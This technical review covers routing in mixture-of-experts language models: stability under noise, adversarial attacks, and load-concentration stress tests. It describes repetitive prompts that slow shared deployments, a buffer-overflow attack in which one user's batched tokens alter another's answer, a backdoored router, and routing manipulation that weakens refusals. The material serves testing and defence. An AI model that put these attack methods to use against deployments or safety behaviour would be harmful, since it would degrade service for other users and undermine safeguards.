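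Suppose the scores are 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0, and k is 2. The margin between the second and third experts is 0.1, so errors below 0.05 in each score cannot change the selection. Larger errors may also leave it unchanged, as when every score rises by 5. The term "margin" is also used for the gap between the first expert and the last one selected, which Li, Jin and colleagues use to detect under-specialisation, and for the gap between the first and second experts. Both gaps are 1.8 here, and neither measures how close the second and third experts are. In a model with a selection offset, the margin must be computed from the scores with the offset added, because those determine the selection.

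Raw margins depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the router's weights doubles every margin, but it also doubles the effect of noise on the scores, so the routing is exactly as stable as before. For a router with linear scores, noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate of the token's vector changes the gap between experts i and j by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$. The probability that the two experts at the cutoff change places is therefore

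$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma \lVert w_{(k)} - w_{(k+1)} \rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two weight vectors are a distance of 2 apart and σ is 0.02, a margin of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.6%, and a margin of 0.02 gives 31%. A log that contains full scores is enough to calculate this for every token without running the model again.

### What noise tests have found

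In *L2R*, Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026) trained language models of the OLMoE design (64 experts per layer, k = 8) with several kinds of router. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the routers' inputs.

| Router | Top-1 stability | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Two-dimensional, ordinary scores | 0.673 | 0.831 |
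| Two-dimensional, bounded scores | 0.985 | 0.992 |

The fragile variant compresses each token to two numbers before comparing it with the 64 experts, which leaves the experts crowded together. The gap between its two highest expert scores averaged 0.01. Limiting the influence of vector length on the scores raised that gap to 0.18 and restored stability.

The cosine router shows why raw score gaps are misleading. Yang and colleagues count a gap of less than 0.2 between the top two scores as a low margin. With the cosine router, 94% of tokens had a low margin, yet 96% of tokens kept their top expert. Cosine scores lie on a small scale, so a gap of 0.2 is large for them.

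Even a stability of 0.974 could mean many routing changes across the model's 16 layers. If 2.6% of tokens changed their top expert independently in each layer, about a third would do so in at least one layer. However, the fragile router did not visibly harm quality. Its model averaged 40.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 39.6% for the linear router, although a difference this small means little after such short training.

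A master's thesis by Li (2025), *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, reports a much lower figure, a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.650. Li fine-tuned IBM's Granite 3.1 model, which has three billion parameters, on school science questions. The noise entered just before a layer's attention part, one layer at a time, so that changes in one layer didn't carry over into the next. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, repeated the test on two more models and at four noise levels:

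| Noise level | Granite (k = 8) | DeepSeek-MoE (k = 6) | Qwen1.5-MoE (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 0.002 | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.712 | 0.614 |
| 0.010 | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.532 |
| For comparison: one expert replaced | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

These are averages over ten layers per model. The researchers picked these layers because they were especially fragile, so the models as a whole are probably more stable. In Granite, the instability was concentrated in the first two layers, the last four and two groups in between. Stability drops sharply in all three models between noise levels of 0.002 and 0.005, and much less steeply on either side. The margin argument predicts a smoother decline, and the sharp drop remains unexplained. The result of a test at a single noise level could depend heavily on whether that level was above or below the drop.

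These results can't show whether the linear router in *L2R* is more stable than Granite's, because the two tests scaled their noise differently. Yang and colleagues used a fixed standard deviation of 0.02. Routers usually receive normalised vectors, with typical entries of about 1, so this noise was probably about 2% as long as the vector itself. Li and Wicker multiplied the noise level by the average length of a token's vector and used the result as the standard deviation in every coordinate. Granite's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about √1,536, or 39, times its standard deviation. The noise is therefore about 20% as long as the vector at level 0.005, and about 39% at 0.010. Granite's router received the larger disturbance despite the lower noise level, and Li and Wicker's description of the noise as very small is hard to accept.

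The two tests also add noise at different points. If noise is added before attention, it mixes with noise from other tokens before reaching the router. To make results comparable, a report should give the length of the disturbance at the router's input relative to the length of the input vector.

Li and Wicker also tried to make routing more stable by replacing the fixed router scores with a learned probability distribution. They drew 35 samples from it and selected experts by their average probability. At noise level 0.005, this raised the overlap from 0.650 to 0.886 in Granite, but only from 0.712 to 0.758 in DeepSeek-MoE and from 0.614 to 0.672 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

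In the thesis, choosing experts at random, with probabilities based on the router's scores, gave a higher overlap (0.722) than always taking the top k (0.650). This is puzzling because random choice should normally make two runs differ more. Both runs may have used the same random draws, which would hide the variation that users of such a router would experience. Tests of randomised routers should use fresh draws for each run and include a pair of runs without noise.

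### When a changed route matters

A changed route may be harmless. Suppose a small change in the input replaces expert a with expert b at the cutoff, and both have a mixing weight of about g. The layer's output then jumps by

$$g \left(F_b(x) - F_a(x)\right)$$

The jump in output is small if the swapped expert's weight is small or the two experts produce similar outputs. In a softmax router without an offset, the selected expert most likely to be swapped out is also the one with the lowest weight of the k. A selection offset weakens this protection because it can bring an expert with a high weight close to the cutoff.

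*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar condition for a model that blends its experts smoothly instead of selecting a few. With two equally weighted experts, the router's contribution to the model's sensitivity is a quarter of the difference between the experts' outputs, multiplied by the distance between their router weight vectors. If the experts' outputs are similar at the boundary, which side a token falls on doesn't matter much.

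An experiment by Labzin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much routing changes harm a real model. They replaced OLMoE's routing information in some layers with a prediction based on earlier layers. Their best predictor recovered 70% of the original experts, and OLMoE's next-token prediction error rose by 0.118 per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%. A much cruder predictor recovered 32% of the experts, and the error rose by 0.593, which lowers that probability by about 45%. Changing a large share of the routes clearly did harm, but these changes came from a predictor's mistakes, and swaps between nearly tied experts may well do less.

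Noise changes the experts' inputs as well as the routes, so a worse answer after a noise test doesn't show that rerouting caused the decline. To separate the two effects, a tester can record the routes for the original input and force the model to use them on the changed input. If the answer is just as bad with the original routes, rerouting didn't cause the decline. The reverse test forces the changed routes onto the original input and measures the effect of rerouting alone.

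### Attacks on routers and experts

Adversarial tests search for the small input change that does the most damage, which random noise rarely produces. Their results conflict on whether the router or the experts are weaker.

In 2022, Puigcerver and colleagues attacked image classifiers and found that mixture-of-experts models were more robust than ordinary networks that used the same computation per image, even though the attacks often changed which experts processed an image. The researchers concluded that the experts were highly redundant. This redundancy makes the result less encouraging, since a model with interchangeable experts is robust to routing errors partly because its routing doesn't achieve much.

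Their theory explains how dividing the data can help. For linear experts with fixed routes, they compared how strongly an expert's output and a single model's output can respond to a small change in the input. The expert's response can be smaller by a factor of up to √E if each expert's data lies in its own set of directions. But the single model can also be the less sensitive one. In one of their examples, the second group's inputs are exactly the negatives of the first group's, but the targets are the same. The best single linear model then ignores its input, so attacks cannot change its output, but it has learned nothing, much like a collapsed router whose routes never change.

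Work published in 2025 found that the experts were more vulnerable to attack than the router. In 2026, stronger attacks on the routers of video models cut accuracy sharply. Both findings can be correct, because a failed attack shows only that that attack was too weak. Routers are also harder to attack by standard methods, which follow the gradient of the model's error. As in training, this gradient contains no information about the experts that didn't run. An attack can therefore miss a damaging route just beyond the cutoff for selecting experts and make the router look robust.

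A fair comparison would allow the same size of change and the same search effort against each part, then use forced routes to find which part caused the errors. It should also report accuracy and routing changes separately, because the 2022 results show that many routes can change without a matching loss of accuracy.

Defences also need testing against attacks designed to get around them. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a 2023 training method made image models considerably more resistant by alternating between hardening the router and hardening the experts. That fits the view that either the router or the experts can be the weak point.

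### Why sparse routing can filter noise

Although noise can change routes, Sun and colleagues argue that routing can also protect a model from noise. In their simplified setting, each kind of input has its own block of features, and the other blocks contain only noise. A dense model, which has no experts, has to process every block, while an expert processes only the block for its kind of input.

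They derive the best linear weights for both. If each block has one feature with variance $s^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and a share p of inputs belongs to each block, the best weights are the true weight β multiplied by

$$\frac{p s^2}{p s^2 + \sigma^2} \;\text{ (dense)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2} \;\text{ (expert)}$$

With eight equally common kinds of input, β = 1, $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the dense model's weight is 0.33 and the expert's is 0.80. The dense model's weight is smaller because each feature is pure noise on seven inputs out of eight. The dense model's average squared error is 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the right expert.

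These figures assume every input reaches the right expert. A wrong expert reads only noise, and its average squared error is 1.16, worse than the 1.0 from always answering zero. If misrouting were equally likely for all inputs, the experts would lose their advantage once the router sent about 49% of inputs to the wrong one. This threshold is high, but it depends on the noise level and on how different the blocks are.

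Sun and colleagues justify assuming near-perfect routing by arguing that choosing an expert amounts to simple clustering when blocks are clearly separated and the signal is strong. They consider experts made by grouping the neurons of a trained dense model, which provides labels for training the router. Routers in most large models are trained together with their experts and have no such labels. The assumption is also weakest when noise is strong, which is when a stability test is most informative. The theory explains why correct routing helps against noise, but it doesn't predict how often a trained router will choose the wrong expert.

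### Typos and paraphrases

The noise tests in *L2R* and *Variational Routing* add Gaussian noise to hidden vectors. Their results don't carry over to the changes users make, such as misspelling words, changing the punctuation or asking the same question in different ways, because the tests include none of these.

The effect of random noise on routing gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of a typo that changes a token's vector by the same amount, partly because the effect depends on the direction of the change. Labzin and colleagues point out that with E experts, at most E − 1 directions in a token's vector can affect how the experts rank. For OLMoE, that is 63 directions out of 2,048, so only about 3% of the noise's squared length lies in directions that can affect the ranking. A typo changes the vector in a systematic way and could put much more of the change into those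 directions, or less if the model has learned to treat the misspelt word like the correct one.

Edits are also harder to score. A misspelt word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, and those tokens may appropriately take a different route, since experts in early layers respond to particular scripts and words. It is better to compare routing on the unchanged words after the typo. These match one to one, so the tester can compute Jaccard overlap as usual, preferably by distance from the typo to see whether the change in routing fades.

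The tokens of two paraphrases can rarely be matched one to one, so it is more practical to compute each version's expert loads and compare them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as for two languages. The baseline is the divergence between two texts on the same topic that mean different things. If paraphrases diverge as much as those texts do, the router is responding to the wording at least as much as to the meaning. Some experts may handle style or grammar, so this isn't necessarily a fault, and the tester should also check whether the answers stay correct.

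Existing evidence on natural changes is only indirect. Puigcerver and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixture-of-experts models coped better than ordinary networks with naturally corrupted images, but that result concerns accuracy, not routing. The closest evidence for text comes from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who found that the writer of a mathematics solution affected its routing about as much as the problem did. But different writers may have solved the same problem differently, so their effect on routing could reflect content as well as wording.

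## Stress-testing a deployment with inputs that concentrate load

A good router keeps a token's route when a stray space appears in the prompt, but routing can also be too uniform. If nearly all tokens in a batch take the same route, a few experts process most of them. Highly repetitive text has this effect, so operators can use it to test how well a deployment handles concentrated load.

### How repetitive text slows a whole batch

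Tokens with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical router scores, so they go to the same k experts unless the scores at the cutoff are almost tied. In ordinary text, words and contexts vary, so the vectors differ and tokens go to different experts. In highly repetitive text, the tokens start out alike, and attention does little to make their vectors differ because the context is repetitive too.

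Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, measure the spread of N tokens around their mean vector $\bar h$ in each layer as

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2$$

and argue that the routes converge as D shrinks. In Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routing entropy of repetitive text was about the same for 100 tokens as for 16,384, and it hardly depended on which of five system prompts the model received. Load balancing in training doesn't prevent the concentration, because it evens out the average over varied text and normally stops when training ends.

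Concentrated load causes delay mainly while the model reads prompts. The processors that hold the popular experts slow down every layer, and no request in the batch can get its first token until the last layer is done. An ordinary request batched with repetitive ones therefore waits as long as they do, and requests that arrive later wait in the queue. The usual measure is time to first token, the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the answer.

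Small batches can hide the delay that concentrated routing causes. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that an expert's processing time stays flat up to about 160 tokens, because loading the expert's weights takes longer than the computation, then grows linearly. A stress test with a few hundred tokens could therefore show severely concentrated routing but almost no delay.

### The ceiling and the measured delay

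Theoretical maximum imbalance is the highest possible value of R, the busiest processor's load divided by the average. With P processors that each hold E/P experts, it is

$$\text{TMI} = \frac{\min(k,\, E/P)}{k/P} = \min\!\left(P,\, \frac{E}{k}\right)$$

The numerator is the largest number of a token's k experts that can sit on one processor, and the denominator is the average number per processor.

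The latency amplification ratio compares the time for a batch containing repetitive requests with the time for the same batch of ordinary ones:

$$\text{LAR} = \frac{T_{\text{repetitive}}}{T_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Huang and colleagues computed it separately for the expert layers and for time to first token. They ran 13 open models on two, four and eight processors, and some also on 16 and 32. The ordinary requests were 2,048 real conversations of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, in batches of 16,384 tokens. They then replaced half or all of the requests with repetitive text. The table gives some of the results.

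| Model | Processors | Ceiling on R | LAR of expert layers (half / all repetitive) | LAR of time to first token (half / all repetitive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 4 | 2.01 / 2.68 | 1.61 / 2.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 | 8 | 1.49 / 2.11 | 1.50 / 1.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 8 | 1.18 / 1.35 | 1.07 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 8 | 1.42 / 1.89 | 1.12 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 16 | 2.28 / 3.22 | 1.53 / 2.15 |
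| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 32 | 32 | 1.65 / 2.41 | 1.32 / 1.63 |

Mixtral has eight experts per layer and selects two for each token, so on eight processors each holds one expert and the ceiling on R is 1/(2/8) = 4. If every token picks the same two experts, two processors have four times the average load and six are idle, however the experts are placed. The expert layers took only 2.68 times as long as with ordinary text, likely in part because ordinary text doesn't load the processors evenly. If its R were 1.5, a rise to 4 would multiply the load on the busiest processor by 2.67. Time to first token rose by a factor of 2.48, less than the expert layers' time, because it includes work such as attention that doesn't depend on routing.

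Qwen3-30B has 128 experts and selects eight for each token. On 32 processors, each holds four experts, so the ceiling on R is 4/(8/32) = 16. R reaches this ceiling only if four of the eight popular experts share a processor, which is rare because someone writing repetitive text can't choose which experts it activates. If the eight experts were scattered at random, they would all be on different processors in 48% of layers (R = 4), and in nearly all the others the busiest processor would hold two of them (R = 8). The average R would be about 6.2. The expert layers took 3.22 times as long, which again makes sense if ordinary text was already unbalanced, and time to first token rose by a factor of 2.15.

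The ceiling therefore predicts the delay poorly. Kimi-Linear has the highest ceiling in the table but one of the smaller increases in time to first token.

The most striking figures, 2.48 and 2.15, come from batches containing only repetitive requests. Ordinary users have no requests in those batches, so they would notice only a longer queue. The factors that apply to an ordinary request in a batch where half the requests are repetitive are 1.61 and 1.53.

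Huang and colleagues advise operators to limit the number of processors because amplification grows with it, from 1.14 on two processors to 2.15 on 32 for Qwen3-30B. But amplification is a ratio, and the advice would need times in seconds to support it. If a deployment normally took 2.5 seconds on eight processors and one second on 32, then under the stress test it would take about 3.1 seconds on eight and 2.2 on 32, so the larger deployment would still be faster.

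### Two measures that need correcting

The bottleneck score is meant to show how strongly an input concentrates load on one processor. If $\rho_{l,i}$ is the share of tokens in layer l that select expert i, and processor r holds the set of experts $\mathcal{E}_r$, the score over L layers is

$$B = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_r \frac{P}{E}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}_r} \rho_{l,i}$$

The factor P/E averages over all the experts on a processor, including those that receive no tokens. This makes the score hard to interpret, because its maximum, min(1, kP/E), depends on the number of processors. For Qwen3-30B, the maximum is 0.125 on two processors, 0.5 on eight and 1 on 16 or more. A score of 0.5 therefore means the worst possible concentration on eight processors, but only half the maximum on 16 or more.

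Multiplying B by E/k gives R, averaged over layers, because the shares in each layer add up to k. This conversion matters most when comparing models. On four processors, the expert layers of Mixtral and Llama-4-Scout slowed down by almost the same factor, 1.93 and 1.89. The unconverted scores that Huang and colleagues report, 0.56 for Mixtral and 0.25 for Llama-4-Scout, make Mixtral look much harder hit, but the corresponding values of R are 2.2 and 4.0, the maximum. The claim that models with many experts per layer resist concentration better rests largely on the unconverted score, so it needs to be checked against R.

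The average score over many repetitive inputs is not the probability that an input will cause trouble, although the paper suggests it is. An average of 0.5 could come from inputs that all score 0.5 or from a mix of very high and very low scores. It is better to report the distribution of scores, or at least the share of inputs above a stated R.

The effective number of attracting experts describes how many experts the load concentrates on across different repetitive inputs. The researchers counted, for each expert, the inputs that sent it more than 90% of their tokens. With $v_i$ such inputs for expert i out of M inputs in total, they define

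$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{v_i}{M}$$

Entropy is defined for shares that sum to one, and these generally don't. A single input can count for anywhere from zero to k experts, so the sum can lie anywhere between 0 and k. If every input sent all its tokens to the same eight experts, each of those experts would have a share of 1, and the formula would give one expert instead of eight. If the inputs were spread evenly over all 128 experts of Qwen3-30B, the formula would give 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion. Dividing each count by the sum of all the counts, $p_i = v_i / \sum_j v_j$, gives 8 in the first case and 128 in the second.

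The published values for the middle layers of Qwen3-30B are close to k, so the researchers probably made this correction. If so, nearly all repetitive inputs went to the same eight experts in those layers, whatever the text was, most likely because these experts respond to repetition itself. A defender can therefore identify these experts in advance and put them on different processors. The first three layers and the last ones spread the inputs over more experts.

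### Delays in public services and missed deadlines

Huang and colleagues also timed requests to eight models on commercial services, using 100 repetitive and 100 ordinary prompts for each. Every model was slower on the repetitive prompts. Mixtral took 25.8 seconds on average to return the first token for repetitive prompts and 5.3 seconds for ordinary ones, a ratio of 4.9.

That is more than routing alone should cause. Mixtral's ceiling is at most 4 for any number of processors, and it applies only to the expert layers, not to the whole wait. Sampling error could explain the excess, since the 95% interval for the ratio reaches down to 3.1. It is a weaker explanation for Kimi-Linear, where the ratio was 7.1 with a lower limit of 4.7. The highest amplification the researchers measured on their own processors for the same version of that model was 1.63.

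Several things other than routing could slow down these requests. A service may hold unusual prompts for an abuse check, keep them in a longer queue, or process ordinary prompts faster because it has stored parts of them. The service's other traffic and number of processors are also unknown. A small model such as GPT-OSS-20B may run on a single processor, where no processor has to wait for another, yet its ratio was 3.7. A useful control would be to send the same prompts to a model without experts on the same service. If that model slowed down just as much, routing would not be the cause.

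The paper's figures for missed deadlines come from a model of waiting times, not from counting late requests. Suppose a service promises a maximum time to first token that it meets for 99% of requests. If waiting times follow a log-normal distribution with shape parameter σ, and every wait grows by the factor LAR, the share that still meets the promise is

$$\Phi\!\left(2.326 - \frac{\ln \text{LAR}}{\sigma}\right)$$

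where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.74 and Mixtral's amplification of 2.48, this is 86.4%, so 13.6% of requests would be late instead of 1%. With σ = 1.65, from a collection of conversations with more varied lengths, only 3.8% would be late.

Both results assume that every request is delayed as much as in a fully repetitive batch. With the factor for half-repetitive batches, 1.61, the first figure falls from 13.6% to 4.6%. But the model leaves out the growing queue, which could make delays much worse on a busy service. The values of σ also come from prompt lengths, on the assumption that expert computation accounts for most of the wait. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3-30B on eight processors, where expert layers that took 89% longer raised time to first token by only 22%. An operator can avoid all these assumptions by replaying recorded traffic on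 a test deployment and counting the late requests.

### What moving experts can fix

The most widely used tool for moving experts between processors, DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB), computes a new placement from recent traffic, by default every ten minutes. Huang and colleagues tested it first with a placement based only on ordinary traffic, then with one based on a mixture of ordinary and repetitive traffic. They also tried a placement designed to separate the attracting experts. Here are their bottleneck scores for Qwen3-30B, converted to R, next to what a random placement would give if all tokens took the same route.

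| Placement | 8 processors | 16 processors | 32 processors | 64 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (calculated) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Based on ordinary traffic | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Based on mixed traffic | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Attracting experts separated | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Lowest possible without copies | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A placement based on ordinary traffic did almost exactly as well as a random placement. This is unsurprising, because it separates the experts that ordinary text uses most, and repetitive text mostly uses others. Including repetitive traffic helped only a little. Separating the attracting experts came close to the best result that moving experts can achieve, but even that result is poor on many processors. Eight experts can occupy at most eight processors, so at least 56 of 64 processors sit idle. For a model with k = 1, such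 as Llama-4-Scout, moving experts makes no difference, because one processor always receives all the load.

The same limit can appear in ordinary traffic. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, found a layer of DeepSeek-R1 in which the busiest of 256 experts received more than 27 times the average load, or over 10% of all assignments. If the layer is spread across 64 processors, the processor that holds this expert has at least 6.7 times the average load, wherever the operator places the other experts.

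Relocation is also slow compared with changes in traffic, so a burst of repetitive requests can end before the next relocation. In *UltraEP*, Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded loads on 64 processors and found that relocation based on past traffic sometimes made the imbalance worse because the popular experts had since changed. In *vExpert*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the generation phase of DeepSeek-V3.1 with shifting traffic. Periodic relocation raised the ratio of average to maximum processor load only from 0.43 to 0.44, and each relocation stopped the system for a second or more.

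Moving experts for each layer can be faster if the system predicts the load. *FreeBalance* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that feeds the previous layer's output to the next layer's router before attention runs, estimates which experts will be busy, and swaps experts while attention is running. The early estimate identified 74% to 85% of the final selections. With prompts of 8,000 tokens on eight processors, R fell from 2.04 to 1.37 and time to first token fell from 20.5 to 15.7 seconds. But swapping still leaves each expert on one processor, so the lower limits in the table still apply.

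### What copying experts can fix

Copying the busiest experts removes that limit. If all tokens in Qwen3-30B go to the same eight experts, storing four copies of each lets each of 32 processors hold one copy, and splitting the tokens evenly among the copies lowers R from at least 4 to 1. This takes 24 extra copies per layer, fewer than one per processor.

Copies of experts use memory that the system also needs to store the tokens of ongoing requests. The usual approach adds at least one copy per layer on every processor. Zhao and colleagues found that for Kimi-K2 on 48 processors, this took 75% of the memory for ongoing requests, and the system handled 46% less traffic than with no copies. Most of the copies were unnecessary, because balance hardly improved beyond 16 copies per layer. Adding copies only to the layers that benefited raised throughput by an average of 14% over the usual approach.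 But this plan relies on recorded traffic, so it could fail to copy the experts that repetitive text attracts.

Copies of an expert help only if the system splits tokens well between them, and a good split quickly goes out of date. Li, Wang and So (2026), in *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, used recorded routing to calculate the best split at each step of generation. Reusing a split for one more step lost 62% to 92% of its benefit. On 64 processors, a placement fitted to past traffic with fixed splits did worse than no balancing. Processors spent 21% of the reserved time on expert work, compared with 24% under the default placement. The fitted placement had put copies of the two busiest experts on the same processor, on the assumption that the split would adapt. With the best split at every step, the same placement reached 29%.

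Dividing tokens between existing copies of an expert takes microseconds, but making new copies means moving weights. Wei and colleagues do both for every layer of every batch, after routing, so they don't need to predict the load. This lowered R from 1.30–4.01 to 1.01–1.04. The method needs very fast links between dozens of processors, and they consider it impractical on ordinary clusters.

*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) also responds to the actual load. When a processor exceeds a set limit, the system sends the excess tokens and the expert's weights to the least loaded processors. In tests of a single layer with up to 95% of tokens concentrated on one expert, it was up to five times as fast as standard expert parallelism and used as little as a quarter of the peak memory. An overloaded processor can run out of memory and crash, so a stress test should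 record peak memory as well as delay.

These results come from ordinary requests or from artificially concentrated loads. Methods that react to the load of the current batch should also handle repetitive prompts, but this needs a direct test.

A system could also reject repetitive prompts before they reach the model. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical because it would need a second language model to score each prompt, and because legitimate code can also be very predictable. But in their measurements at 2,048 tokens, the average perplexity was 1.08 for repetitive text, compared with 4.0 for code and 10.4 for ordinary text. Individual prompts may still overlap, but a simple check of how well a prompt compresses might separate most cases without a second model. This check wouldn't catch concentrated load from other causes.

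### Reporting results with defences on and off

A single result can't separate the router's behaviour from the protection around it. Operators need to test with the defences off, to see how strongly the model concentrates load, and again with them on, to see what users would experience. Both results matter because the defences are optional and some operators will run without them. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, note in the documentation page *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)* that the benefit may only match the overhead when each chip holds around eight experts, and they advise operators to measure it first. On ordinary traffic the gains can be small. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports throughput gains of 1.5% to 4.7% for one method on DeepSeek-V3-style models. An operator who sees only such figures could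 reasonably switch off a defence that matters a great deal under stress.

The defence's own cost has to count against it. If the slowest processor takes $T_{\text{before}}$ without the defence and $T_{\text{after}}$ with it, and the defence itself adds $T_{\text{defence}}$ to the wait, then the net gain, following *ReaLB* (2026), is

$$T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{defence}}$$

A method can therefore improve R and still make the system slower.

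The amplification ratio is particularly misleading here because a defence can raise it while making everything faster. FreeBalance cut time to first token on ordinary text from 20.5 to 15.7 seconds. If it also cut the time for repetitive text from 40 to 35 seconds, the ratio would rise from 2.0 to 2.2 even though both times fell. A report should give the time to first token in seconds for ordinary and repetitive batches, each with the defence on and off, together with R, the number of processors and the batch size.

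For defences that adapt over time, the test should run once as soon as the repetitive traffic begins and again after the system has had time to respond. It should run on a separate test deployment, since it would slow down real users on a live one. A good result does not rule out a tampered router. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a router can behave normally on ordinary traffic and overload one processor only when a particular input appears.

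### When one user's tokens displace another's

In a system without capacity limits, repetitive requests delay other users but shouldn't change their answers, apart from rounding effects. Capacity limits keep the delay small by capping the load on each expert, but the assignments they drop may belong to other users, whose answers could then change. A stress test that measures only time to first token would miss those changes.

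Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2, and a batch has 1,000 tokens. With a capacity factor of 1.5, each expert accepts up to 375 assignments. Half the tokens are repetitive, and all of these choose experts 1 and 2. The other half are ordinary, and their 1,000 assignments are spread evenly, 125 to each expert. The ordinary tokens lose no assignments if they come first in the batch, but if the repetitive tokens come first, they fill experts 1 and 2, and the ordinary tokens lose all 250 of their assignments there, a quarter of their total.

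Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, first showed that one user could change another's answer in this way. They used Mixtral, which normally has no capacity limit, and added a limit of 38 tokens per expert. The batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each. One prompt was the sum 1 + 1, and the researchers searched for texts for the other seven that would change the model's answer to it. After 60 rounds, the other prompts had filled one expert, which left no room there for one of the sum's tokens, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

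Hayes and colleagues call this a toy demonstration. The unmodified model gave the correct answer a probability of only 25.9%, so a small disturbance was enough to change its answer, and the researchers controlled the rest of the batch and its order. The search failed at capacity factors of 2 and above, and when the sum came first or the order was random, but these failures apply only to one simple search method. The experiment mainly shows that capacity limits can let one user's inputs affect another user's outputs, which ordinary benchmarks don't test for.

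One of the safeguards that Hayes and colleagues suggest is to run a sensitive request twice with the batch in a different order and compare the outputs. The idea extends naturally to a paired test of a whole deployment. The tester runs each request four times:

- twice in the same batch of ordinary requests, to measure differences due to rounding;
- once among different ordinary requests, to measure everyday interference;
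- once among repetitive requests, to measure interference under stress.

All batches should have the same number of tokens, and the model should always choose the most probable next token, so that neither batch size nor random sampling affects the comparison. The tested request should appear early in some batches and late in others.

Suppose that, of 500 requests, two get changed answers when the same batch is repeated, ten when they are batched with different ordinary requests, and 60 when they are batched with repetitive ones. The change rates are 0.4%, 2% and 12%, so repetitive neighbours add 10 percentage points of interference beyond that from ordinary ones. The tester can check the log of dropped assignments to see whether capacity limits are a plausible cause, and can confirm it by repeating the test without the limits. Changed answers aren't necessarily worse, so the tester should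 also score them for accuracy.

The same runs measure delay more precisely than a comparison of two separate sets of requests. Prompt lengths vary widely, but each request has the same length in all four batches, so the tester can compute an amplification ratio for each request and report the median and 95th percentile of those ratios.

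## Measuring how safety behaviour depends on particular experts

Losing an expert matters most when the rest of the model can't compensate. This may be true of experts involved in refusing harmful requests. If refusal depends on a few experts, a change in routing could weaken it while the model otherwise works normally. Researchers have weakened refusals in tests by manipulating routing. Routine changes, such as fine-tuning a model for a new task or running fewer experts per token to save time, also affect routing.

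Whether harmful requests take different routes from harmless ones is a separate question from whether refusals depend on a few experts. An expert could run on every prompt and still be essential for refusing. Another could run mostly on harmful prompts because it handles words about chemistry, and play no part in the refusal. Researchers can compare routes by counting how often each expert runs, but to find out what a refusal depends on, they have to change experts or routes and check the model's answers.

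### Four measures

The simplest measure is the difference in selection frequency. If $f_i^{\text{harm}}$ and $f_i^{\text{safe}}$ are expert i's loads on harmful and harmless prompts, it is

$$d_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{safe}}$$

An expert with 6% of a layer's assignments on harmful prompts and 2% on harmless ones scores 0.04. The entropy of these differences summarises how widely they are spread. One version takes their absolute sizes as shares of the total:

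$$H_d = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{|d_i|}{\sum_j |d_j|}$$

A low value means a few experts account for most of the difference. Small samples inflate this version, because nearly every expert shows some difference by chance.

Frequency shows how much the model uses an expert, not how much the expert affects the result. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, therefore also measured how strongly the model's prediction error C responds to each expert's router weights. For an expert whose weight vector $w_i$ has m entries, the sensitivity is

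$$G_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{ij}}\right|$$

They averaged this separately over harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference. An expert can run constantly and still have low sensitivity if the other selected experts produce nearly the same output. A high value doesn't show that an expert takes part in refusing, because C is the error in predicting the words of the prompt itself, and the model doesn't generate an answer for this measure.

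Safety routing drift compares a model with itself before and after fine-tuning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the router's probabilities for a harmful prompt before fine-tuning (p) and after it (p′):

$$\text{drift} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

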